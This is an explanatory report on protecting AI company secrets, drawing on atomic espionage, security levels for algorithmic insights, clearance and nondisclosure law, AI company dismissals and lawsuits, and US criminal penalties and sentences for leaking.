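The theft of atomic secrets is the best precedent for estimating what a technical leak is worth, because historians have studied it for decades. The best-known spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team that worked on the American bomb. He joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in August 1944 and specialised in implosion, which sets off a bomb by squeezing its core. According to the Nuclear Museum, he passed information to the Soviet Union through a courier, Harry Gold, and also gave the Soviets details of the hydrogen bomb.

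Most estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb programme are fairly similar. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts think his information brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. According to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the programme, told an interviewer that spies such as Fuchs saved "maybe one or two years at most".

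The estimates differ partly because they depend on when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without help. In 1946 the CIA thought the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and they first tested one in August 1949. If the CIA's forecast was a good guide to how long an unaided programme would have taken, espionage could have saved anything from a few months to more than four years. But the CIA may have underestimated Soviet scientists and industry. Some estimates also cover Fuchs alone, while others cover all the atomic spies, whose reports overlapped.

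The people who knew most also had reputations to defend. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show their own achievements. According to History Today, they admitted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails but said it left many questions they had to answer themselves. Flerov, as one of the bomb scientists, had a reason to give a low figure.

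His explanation is still plausible. The Soviets had to make the explosives, build the reactors and produce the plutonium, however much they knew about the American design. Information could shorten the whole programme only where a lack of knowledge was holding it up.

Chips play a similar part in AI. A country that lacks them may gain little from a stolen training method, while one with large data centres but weaker researchers may gain much more. The scientists' remark about false trails also suggests that a company's records of failed experiments could be valuable to a rival. The estimates for Fuchs are a better guide to the theft of insights than to the theft of weights, because stolen weights give the thief a finished product.

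Saving even two years may not have mattered much. The reviewer in History Today considers the time saved insignificant compared with decades of nuclear confrontation. But some people expect the first country with very advanced AI to gain a lasting advantage. If they are right, saving a few months could decide which country gains it.

### Checking claims of damage

Officials often argue that leaks of classified information damage national security. Two famous American leaks that exposed official misconduct give this claim mixed support.

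The Pentagon Papers showed that US governments had misled the public about the Vietnam War. Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer, told the Supreme Court that publication would gravely harm national security. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from it. This is strong evidence that the leak did little harm to national security, since he had argued the opposite and had no obvious reason to defend the leak. But the papers were mostly history, and leaking a current AI technique or a list of weaknesses in a military model could do more harm.

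The second case, Edward Snowden's, is harder to judge. In 2013 Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this programme. Snowden had also taken many documents about foreign intelligence work, and in 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he had caused "tremendous damage" to national security. Both conclusions could be right, because the damage may have come from documents other than those that exposed the phone records programme.

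Outsiders cannot easily test the committee's conclusion, because the public version of its report left out much of the evidence. This secrecy can be justified, since naming a source the agency has lost may put that person in danger or tell an enemy which of its guesses were correct. But an agency also has reason to exaggerate the damage when it wants a leaker punished or when the leak has embarrassed it, and the leaker has reason to understate the damage.

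Leaked information can stay classified long after the spy is convicted. When Max Perutz reviewed a biography of Klaus Fuchs in the *London Review of Books*, the information Fuchs had given the Russians was still classified, so readers could not check claims about the damage against what Fuchs had leaked.

Officials may also underestimate damage because they do not yet know what a rival has received. UK government historians write in *What's the context?* (2020) that the full scale of Soviet espionage in the West emerged only after many years. A damage assessment written in 1950, the year of Fuchs's conviction, would probably have missed some of it. Even a complete list of stolen documents would not have shown how Soviet scientists used them, or what they would have discovered without them.

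The same difficulty arises when AI companies claim that a leak lost them a valuable lead. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can struggle to check a company's reports about its internal models without access to the models themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks. A company could similarly let an independent reviewer examine a leaked technique under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could test how much computing power the technique saves and try to find out when other developers began using it. But if a rival adopted it two months after the leak, the reviewer might still be unable to tell whether the rival had copied it or had been about to discover it.

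## How organisations enforce secrecy without a court

An organisation can rarely prove how much a leak harmed it, so it has good reason to concentrate on preventing leaks. Governments and companies choose whom to trust, limit what each person can see, and record what people do with it. If someone breaks the rules, the organisation can usually take away that person's clearance, job or shares without a criminal trial, and often without any court case.

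### Watching people with access

US agencies keep checking people after giving them a clearance. Clearance holders must report foreign travel and close relationships with foreigners, since a foreign intelligence service could use either to recruit or pressure them. Computer systems also log who opened which file and when.

In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes, after the soldier Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents. These programmes combine access logs with personnel and security records to find behaviour worth investigating. An unusual pattern proves little by itself, because someone who opens 300 files on a Sunday may be stealing them or may be working to a deadline.

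The NSA tightened its controls again after Edward Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, described the changes in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The agency began treating every employee as a possible risk, and it now requires two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for protecting algorithmic insights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The levels are a planning tool that companies have no duty to follow. A company might protect its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

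| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main new rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A confidentiality agreement that explicitly covers insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Need-to-know sharing, security training, formal exit procedures and a way to report security concerns without reprisal |
| 3 | Organised criminals and disgruntled employees | Background screening, named compartments, monitoring for unusual behaviour and no personal devices for AI research |
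| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications and searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A government clearance or equivalent check, no remote work and possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how much the savings depend on the data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read.

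At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, each team's work has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. A researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software flags the transfer because the two teams have never exchanged material before.

At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Dr Chen's copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two researchers then write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff, who are forbidden to move material alone, carry it to her compartment.

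Many AI companies probably already follow much of levels 1 and 2. Level 3 would be stricter, but defence contractors and other firms in sensitive industries already work similarly. Level 4 would go beyond ordinary corporate practice. A security team would compare employees' travel, building entries, meetings and communications, and the company would control parts of their private lives. At level 5, only people within one country's clearance system, or people who had passed an equivalent check, would have access to the most sensitive insights.

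These rules would make research harder. AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas, but at level 5 a person in one of the most sensitive compartments could not work in another at the same time. At level 4, engineers handling sensitive insights could not use coding assistants that send data to an outside company. Security staff might also plant slightly altered training recipes to trace leaks, and a colleague who used one by mistake could waste expensive computing time.

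Nobody has measured how much these measures would slow research. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest ones would be costly but necessary against strong attackers, though they disagreed about when the secrets justified them. Former intelligence specialists mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted their value. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the report is more reliable on how secrets get out than on how the rules would affect a laboratory.

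Outsiders also know little about which measures companies use. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, including by detecting insider threats and limiting access. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that they had done so by the end of 2024. The companies scored 17% on average, and 11, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

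These scores don't show that the companies' security was weak. The companies had not promised to publish their measures, and a company may keep quiet about its monitoring for security reasons. Some of the 16 also do little model development, and the figures are nearly two years old.

### Securing a national project

Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley want the US government to back a single project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government could secure one. The Harris brothers, who work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, interviewed more than 100 specialists. Under their proposals, staff would have to answer detailed questions about their travel and where their relatives live. The project would monitor their communications continuously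 and could inspect their personal phones and laptops.

Harris and Harris think the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses useful information. One specialist told them that it may overlook a criminal record in one county if the person has moved across the country. They propose that private firms run faster checks and the government certify the results, probably under an executive order. The order would also let AI companies dismiss people based on these checks without facing wrongful termination suits. An error in a commercial database could then end the career of someone who had leaked nothing, unless the order also included an appeal.

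Foreign staff are a harder problem. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier AI companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials told them that China puts pressure on people through relatives who live there. The brothers therefore want to consider family ties when vetting staff, although they acknowledge constitutional obstacles. They also want to expand a programme that helps US national laboratories hire foreigners. Excluding people because of their relatives would punish some who had done nothing wrong, and the project would lose some of its best researchers.

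The brothers' account of current security is hard to check because most of their sources are anonymous and parts of the public version are blacked out. They write that China has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading US AI companies. They also describe two weaknesses that a former OpenAI researcher says the company left unfixed for months. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that these claims "appear outdated", Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Greg Allen of CSIS supported the general warning, pointing out that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable.

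The brothers take no position on whether the government should start such a project. If it does, they recommend building new sites far from cities to make it harder for foreign agents to eavesdrop or get inside. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that satellites could easily observe a desert compound and that rivals could attack it before the work was finished. The paper mainly argues against trying to win a monopoly on superintelligence, which China would be unlikely to accept quietly.

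Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note, concludes that it is unclear whether putting all the work in one project would make it more secure overall. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and probably more money for defending them. But it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones.

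Strict rules could also drive away the people the project needs. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if the government tried to send them to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept remote sites and surveillance because they see the work as a calling. Neither prediction is based on a survey of the researchers concerned.

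Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers who developed the five levels, thinks the strictest rules need to apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. He told AI Frontiers that most employees at an AI company do not need to read the full weights. But in the later RAND report, he and his colleagues expect that protecting algorithmic insights would restrict daily work more widely than protecting weights.

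Klaus Fuchs passed the vetting and still leaked secrets from Los Alamos, where the wartime government housed scientists behind fences and controlled their contact with the outside world.

### Losing a security clearance

A US agency can punish a breach of secrecy by reprimanding an employee, suspending them without pay, dismissing them or ending their access to classified information. Losing access is often the most serious of these penalties for people in secret work, because nearly every other job in the field requires a clearance too. A contractor's employee may lose their job as soon as the government withdraws their clearance, even if the contractor wants to keep them.

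Agencies often begin by suspending a person's security clearance, which stops their access while investigators look into a concern. When deciding whether to revoke the clearance, the agency asks whether continued access is clearly consistent with national security, and it must resolve any doubt against the person. It can therefore revoke a clearance over heavy debts, undisclosed foreign contacts or careless handling of documents, without proving that the person leaked anything.

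The person does have some rights within the government. Under a 1995 order by President Clinton, the agency must normally explain its reasons in writing, as far as secrecy allows, and let the person reply. They may hire a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a panel of senior officials. Contractors' employees can usually ask for a hearing before a Defense Department administrative judge.

Courts offer much less help, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that maintained nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of a former drinking problem and past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

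The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Board could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The Board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it and followed the proper procedures, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to other work. Justice Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and the agencies are best placed to predict whether a person might reveal secrets.

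*Egan* concerned the powers of one board, but lower courts have since relied on it to reject other challenges to clearance decisions, including some discrimination claims. Courts are more willing to hear a claim that an agency broke its own procedures. They disagree about whether they can hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee argue that the agency had violated the Constitution by dismissing him for being gay, but it did not decide how far the same reasoning applies to clearance decisions.

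Courts do sometimes intervene. In a 2025 memorandum, President Trump revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That December a federal judge temporarily blocked the revocation because Zaid was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against him and denied him a fair process. The preliminary ruling did not stop agencies from reviewing his clearance in the usual way. Congress has created separate protections for people who lose a clearance because they lawfully reported wrongdoing.

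### Nondisclosure agreements for life

The duty of secrecy continues after a person gives up a clearance. The standard US nondisclosure agreement has no expiry date, so an engineer who spends one year on a classified AI system must still protect what she learned after she retires. The signer also signs over to the government any money earned by disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement.

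Many intelligence employees must also submit writing about their work to the government before anyone else sees it, a process called prepublication review. The government may remove classified information, but not criticism that merely embarrasses it. An author can ask a court to overrule a removal, though judges give great weight to the agency's view of what would harm national security.

The Supreme Court strengthened this system in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for review, but he published *Decent Interval*, a book that criticised the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon, without doing so. The government did not claim in the case that the book revealed any classified information.

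The Court still gave the government all of Snepp's earnings from the book and required him to submit future writing about the agency for review. It awarded the earnings through a constructive trust, which treated the money as the government's from the start. Snepp had received about $60,000 in advances by the time of the lawsuit. The Court ruled without hearing oral argument. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that Snepp's profits did not come from revealing secrets, since by the government's own account he had revealed none.

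The government later used the same remedy against Snowden, who had published a memoir and given paid speeches without submitting them for review. In 2020 a court awarded the government more than $5 million. Five former officials challenged the review system as slow and vague, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2021.

Under *Snepp*, the government can enforce the review duty without showing that the author leaked anything. Suppose the retired engineer writes an essay on why military AI needs better monitoring, using only public facts. If her agreement requires review and she publishes without it, she could lose any fee she earns. If she submits the essay, the agency might approve all of it, but too late for her to publish before Congress votes on the subject.

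### Dismissals and lawsuits by AI companies

AI companies can act even faster against their own staff. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without proving misconduct or showing that a leak did any damage, unless its reason is illegal or their contract gives them more protection.

Companies can enforce secrecy by dismissing employees or threatening to do so, sometimes over minor disclosures. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a personal ranking that placed the unreleased Grok 3 model below some of OpenAI's models for coding. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because he had confirmed that Grok 3 existed, although Musk had already discussed it in public. He resigned. That same month Meta dismissed about 20 employees for leaking, but it did not disclose how many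 of the leaks concerned AI. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who used confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

A company that wants money or a court order has to prove more. Under US trade-secret law, a court can order a person to stop using a secret and to compensate the owner for its losses or hand over what they gained. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. A company can also ask for an injunction before the trial, but it must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. Federal law does not let the judge keep someone out of a new job merely because of what they know.

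In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of copying secrets about its Grok chatbot before he was due to join OpenAI. It also alleged that he had first sold about $7 million of company shares. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the case continued, without finding that he had stolen anything.

xAI then sued OpenAI, which it accused of hiring its staff to obtain its secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, though she let xAI file a new version. xAI had described what its former employees allegedly took, but not enough about what OpenAI itself had done wrong. To win such a case, a company has to connect the new employer to the secret as well as to the employee.

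Scale AI, which prepares training data, also sued a former employee and Mercor, the rival he had joined, in September 2025. These cases involve commercial rivals, so the company can point to customers or research it might lose. A company that sued an employee for warning a newspaper about a safety problem would find its losses harder to prove and would draw more attention to the warning. It could avoid both problems by dismissing the employee instead.

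### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees' shares can make up most of their wealth, which gives AI companies another way to punish them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

A non-disparagement agreement can cover more than a confidentiality agreement. An employee bound only by confidentiality can still say that a published safety report is poor, because the report is public, but a non-disparagement agreement can forbid that opinion too. The company could also threaten the equity of someone who had leaked nothing but had refused to promise silence.

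Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Former employees also worried that OpenAI could exclude them from the share sales it organised, their main way to turn equity into cash.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including one that carried Altman's signature. The signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he had read the relevant clause or knew how managers were using it.

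Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except for the minority whose agreements bound both sides to that promise. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ever took vested equity from anyone under these terms, but employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that it wouldn't.

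### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Harris and Harris say only that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and that the company dismissed him for allegedly leaking. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI have each given a fuller account.

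Aschenbrenner told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he wrote the memo because he thought foreign spies could steal OpenAI's most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared it with some board members. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for very advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often shared documents this way. By his account, when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a passage about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He believed this timetable was already public.

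OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns but disagreed with his description of its security. She added that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, and he acknowledges sending the document to outsiders, but they disagree about OpenAI's motive. The company may have had a genuine rule against sharing such documents and still have enforced it more strictly against a critic. To find out, an independent investigator would need to read the document and check how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar ones. No court has publicly examined the document or OpenAI's treatment of those employees.

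### Standards of proof and rights of appeal

The table compares what an organisation must show before it can impose each sanction in the United States.

| Sanction | What the organisation must show | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by a private company | Usually nothing, if the reason is legal | A court, agency or arbitrator, if the employee claims the reason was illegal or broke a contract |
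| Loss of company equity | Whatever the contract requires | A court or arbitrator |
| Suspension of a clearance | A security concern that needs investigation | Mainly the agency itself |
| Revocation of a clearance | Doubt about whether access is clearly consistent with national security | An internal panel, but courts rarely consider the merits |
| Seizure of earnings | That the author probably broke the agreement | An appeals court |
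| Early injunction | That the company will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm | An appeals court |
| Trade-secret damages | That the person more likely than not misused the secret | An appeals court |

All of these standards are lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires. Federal employees have more protection against dismissal than most private employees. If an agency dismisses an employee for leaking, it must normally persuade the Merit Systems Protection Board that the person probably leaked. But if the agency revokes the person's clearance and dismisses them for lacking one, *Egan* prevents the Board from asking whether the leak happened.

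Private-sector employees must usually challenge a dismissal themselves. They may have lost their salary by then, and they may need records that only the company holds. If their contract requires arbitration, an arbitrator may hear the case in private, so colleagues with the same concern may never learn whether the dismissal was lawful.

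## Criminal penalties in the United States

US offences for disclosing secrets differ in the information they cover, in what prosecutors must prove the defendant knew or intended, and often in who received the secret. An engineer with a security clearance could face up to ten years in prison on each count for giving a classified file to a reporter, and a life sentence for giving it to a foreign government.

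### The main offences

The table gives the maximum prison terms in the current US Code.

| Law | Information covered | State of mind required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 USC 793 | National defense information | Usually a wilful disclosure, though gross negligence is enough for some losses | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, 18 USC 794 | National defense information passed to a foreign government or its agents | Intent or reason to believe that it will injure the US or benefit a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
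| Espionage Act, 18 USC 798 | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful disclosure | 10 years |
| 18 USC 1924 | Classified material that a government employee or contractor removes | Knowing removal, with intent to keep it in an unauthorised place | 5 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2274(a) | Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or benefit a foreign nation | Life |
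| Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2274(b) | Restricted Data | Reason to believe that it will have that effect | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2277 | Restricted Data disclosed by present or former government staff or contractors | Knowing disclosure to someone they know, or should know, lacks authorisation | None, but a fine of up to $12,500 |
| Economic Espionage Act, 18 USC 1831 | Trade secrets | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
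| Economic Espionage Act, 18 USC 1832 | Trade secrets connected with interstate or foreign commerce | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that this will injure the owner | 10 years |
| Export Control Reform Act, 50 USC 4819 | Technology under export control | Wilful violation | 20 years |

These maximum prison terms apply to each count, and a judge can order the sentences to run one after another. Most of the offences also carry a maximum fine of at least $250,000. An individual can be fined up to $5 million for economic espionage and $1 million for an export-control offence.

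In January 2018, Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for removing classified documents from one year to five. Older guides, such as the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), give the earlier figure.

In peacetime, section 794 allows the death penalty only if the disclosure led to the death of a US agent or directly concerned one of the listed subjects, which include nuclear weapons, war plans, communications intelligence and "any other major weapons system". The list does not mention AI, but a model that helps run a missile defence system could fall within it.

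Accidents seldom lead to prosecution. No law seems to punish people who mishandle classified information through no fault of their own, and the gross negligence rule in section 793 requires extreme carelessness. The Congressional Research Service found only one charge under that rule between 2000 and 2017. The defendant was an FBI agent suspected of supplying secrets to a Chinese national for 20 years, and he pleaded guilty to making false statements instead. Military courts have been somewhat stricter. One convicted a serviceman who had mixed two classified messages with his personal mail and left them in a friend's desk drawer.

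### Why a good motive is no excuse

Most prosecutions for leaks to the press rely on two parts of section 793. One covers insiders with lawful access to national defense information, and the other anyone who holds it without permission. Under both, prosecutors must show that the defendant wilfully passed the information to someone not entitled to receive it.

In criminal law, "wilfully" generally means that the person knew their conduct was unlawful, not that they wanted to do harm. An analyst who gives a report to a newspaper, knowing that this is unlawful, acts wilfully even if she hopes that publication will prevent a war.

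When someone discloses information without handing over a document or other object, prosecutors must also prove that the person had "reason to believe" the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They therefore have less to prove against an analyst who hands over a report than against one who recites it from memory.

Judges have disagreed about what "reason to believe" means. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court said that similar words in other parts of the Espionage Act required bad faith. In 2006 Judge T. S. Ellis applied this idea to leaks of spoken information, ruling that the government had to prove the defendants meant to harm the United States or help a foreign government.

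The judges in the cases of Thomas Drake, an NSA official, and John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, declined to follow Ellis. They ruled that a person can have reason to believe a disclosure could cause harm without intending any. The judge in Kiriakou's case added that a jury can largely infer that the defendant had such reason from the information's classification, if the defendant was trained to handle secrets. An appeals court had already cast doubt on Ellis's reading in 2009 without settling the question, according to the Congressional Research Service.

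An AI engineer with a security clearance would struggle to argue that she saw no possible harm in revealing information marked Secret. The argument would be stronger for an engineer without a clearance who revealed an unmarked company report, since no official had warned her about it.

The jury must still decide whether the information relates to the national defense, and the government must show that its disclosure could have damaged the United States or been useful to a foreign country. The government doesn't have to show that any damage occurred.

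### Charging the people who receive secrets

Judge Ellis made his ruling in the case against Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who had never worked for the government. They were lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel group. According to the 2005 indictment, they obtained national defense information from officials, including the Pentagon analyst Lawrence Franklin, and passed it on to journalists and Israeli diplomats.

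Neither lobbyist had a security clearance or had promised to keep the government's secrets. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, relying on the part of section 793 that covers people who hold national defense information without permission. Another part of the section makes it a crime to obtain defense documents while knowing, or having reason to believe, that someone broke the Espionage Act to get them.

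The lobbyists argued that prosecuting them for conversations about foreign policy violated the First Amendment. Ellis refused to dismiss the charges, but he required prosecutors to show bad faith, which made the charges much harder to prove. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2009. Franklin had already pleaded guilty, and Ellis reduced his sentence of more than 12 years to probation with ten months' confinement outside prison.

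Someone who receives a leak can therefore face charges, but the case is weak evidence of whether a jury would convict. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked classified information. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. His plea ended the case before an appeals court could decide how far the First Amendment protects publishers.

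The same rules would apply to AI researchers outside government. Suppose a contractor sends a classified safety evaluation to a friend at a non-profit that tests AI models. If the friend knows the evaluation is classified and forwards it to colleagues without clearances, she too may have committed a crime.

### The government's case against a public-interest excuse

US law gives defendants no general right to argue that the public benefited from a leak. Officials defend this rule partly on democratic grounds. Samuel Loring Morison, a Navy analyst, gave a British defence magazine secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that if the First Amendment protected such leaks, one disgruntled employee could derail programmes that elected representatives had approved.

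Prosecutors made a similar point in 2019 when they charged Henry Kyle Frese, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with giving secrets to two journalists. The US Department of Justice's *Defense Intelligence Agency Employee Arrested for Leaking Classified Information to Journalists* quotes the US attorney, G. Zachary Terwilliger, as saying that disclosing secrets "unilaterally" for personal gain "is not selfless or heroic, it is criminal". That argument fits Frese, who allegedly wanted to help one journalist's career and appeared to be in a relationship with her, but it is weaker against a leaker who expects to gain nothing.

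Officials also argue that insiders cannot judge the harm a leak would do. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said of a later case that leaks put "intelligence sources, ongoing operations, and our officers" at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI arrests Ian Brinksman, government contractor accused of leaking classified defense information* (2026). An analyst may misjudge the harm because they don't know which human source a report depends on, and compartmentation makes such mistakes more likely. But the officials who decide what to keep secret can be wrong too, as Erwin Griswold later admitted about the Pentagon Papers.

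A trial about the public interest could also reveal more secrets. If a defendant claimed that a surveillance programme was useless, the government might have to describe the programme's successes to reply. Congress passed a law in 1980 to help judges protect classified evidence, partly because defendants had threatened to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped their cases. The law lets the government offer summaries in place of some documents, so some of these trials would still be possible.

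These are arguments against letting an insider or a jury decide whether a leak does more good than harm. They leave open the possibility that some leaks do. Some reformers want to let juries make that decision in limited cases.

### Maximum and actual sentences

Few people convicted of leaking serve close to the maximum sentence. The table compares some well-known leakers and spies, none of whom disclosed AI secrets.

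| Person and year of sentence | What they disclosed | Who received it | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1950 | Atomic bomb research | The Soviet Union | 14 years, in Britain |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, 1951 | Atomic and other military secrets | The Soviet Union | Death |
| Chelsea Manning, 2013 | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents | WikiLeaks | 35 years |
| Reality Winner, 2018 | One NSA report on Russian interference in the 2016 election | A news site | 5 years 3 months |
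| Daniel Hale, 2021 | Documents about US drone strikes | A journalist | 3 years 9 months |
| Joshua Schulte, 2024 | CIA hacking tools | WikiLeaks | 40 years, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse |
| Jack Teixeira, 2024 | Documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects | An online chat group | 15 years |
| Asif Rahman, 2025 | Documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran | People without authorisation, after which they spread online | 3 years 1 month |

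The recipient greatly affected the penalties in the atomic cases. The Rosenbergs were convicted of conspiring to commit espionage in wartime, which was punishable by death under the Espionage Act. Fuchs almost certainly gave the Soviet Union more valuable information than they did, but the offence he admitted under British law carried at most 14 years, and he served about nine.

The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, treat helping a foreign government much more severely than leaking. For a defendant with no criminal record, and before any adjustments, disclosing Top Secret information with intent to help a foreign government carries 30 years to life (level 42). An ordinary unauthorised disclosure of Top Secret information carries about seven to nine years (level 29).

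Among people who leaked to the public, the number and type of documents seem to affect sentences more than motive does. Winner leaked one report, while Manning leaked hundreds of thousands of documents. Schulte exposed tools the CIA was using to break into phones and computers. WikiLeaks claimed at the time that its source for the tools wanted a public debate about cyberweapons, but Schulte still received one of the longest sentences ever given to a leaker.

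A guilty plea usually shortens a sentence. Winner, Hale and Rahman all pleaded guilty, while Manning and Schulte were convicted of their most serious offences after trials. Teixeira also pleaded guilty but received 15 years, because he had posted secrets repeatedly for more than a year and admitted six counts. The effect of motive is hard to isolate in his case, because he seems to have wanted to impress his friends but also leaked far more than Winner did.

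Judges can consider motive when sentencing. Hale wrote to his judge about his guilt over people killed in drone strikes he had worked on. The judge replied that Hale could have spoken out against the strikes without taking documents, but gave him less than half the ten-year maximum for the single count he admitted.

Prosecutors can lower the penalty much further by choosing a lesser charge. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks that contained highly classified information. In 2015 he pleaded guilty only to removing classified material, then a misdemeanour, and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. Drake received a year's probation after prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges. A president can also shorten a long sentence, as Obama did when he commuted Manning's after she had spent about seven years in custody.

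### The charge against Ian Brinksman

On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a government contractor, and accused him of passing national defense information to his girlfriend, who publishes a Substack newsletter. He had a Top Secret clearance and worked as a systems developer for a company that served the agency where he had previously worked. Nothing made public suggests that the information concerned AI.

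An FBI affidavit alleges that Brinksman, a government contractor, repeatedly opened classified intelligence reports and then communicated with a girlfriend who writes a Substack. On at least five occasions in 2026, she allegedly published articles with information that matched the reports. The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026), a Reuters story, lists the evidence as phone records, emails, badge swipes and database logs.

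The logs may show that Brinksman read the reports, but other people probably read them too. To convict him, prosecutors must prove that he passed on the reports' contents. If he did so only in conversation, they must also prove that he had reason to believe the disclosure could cause harm or help another country. His clearance and the Top Secret markings would make this second point easier to prove.

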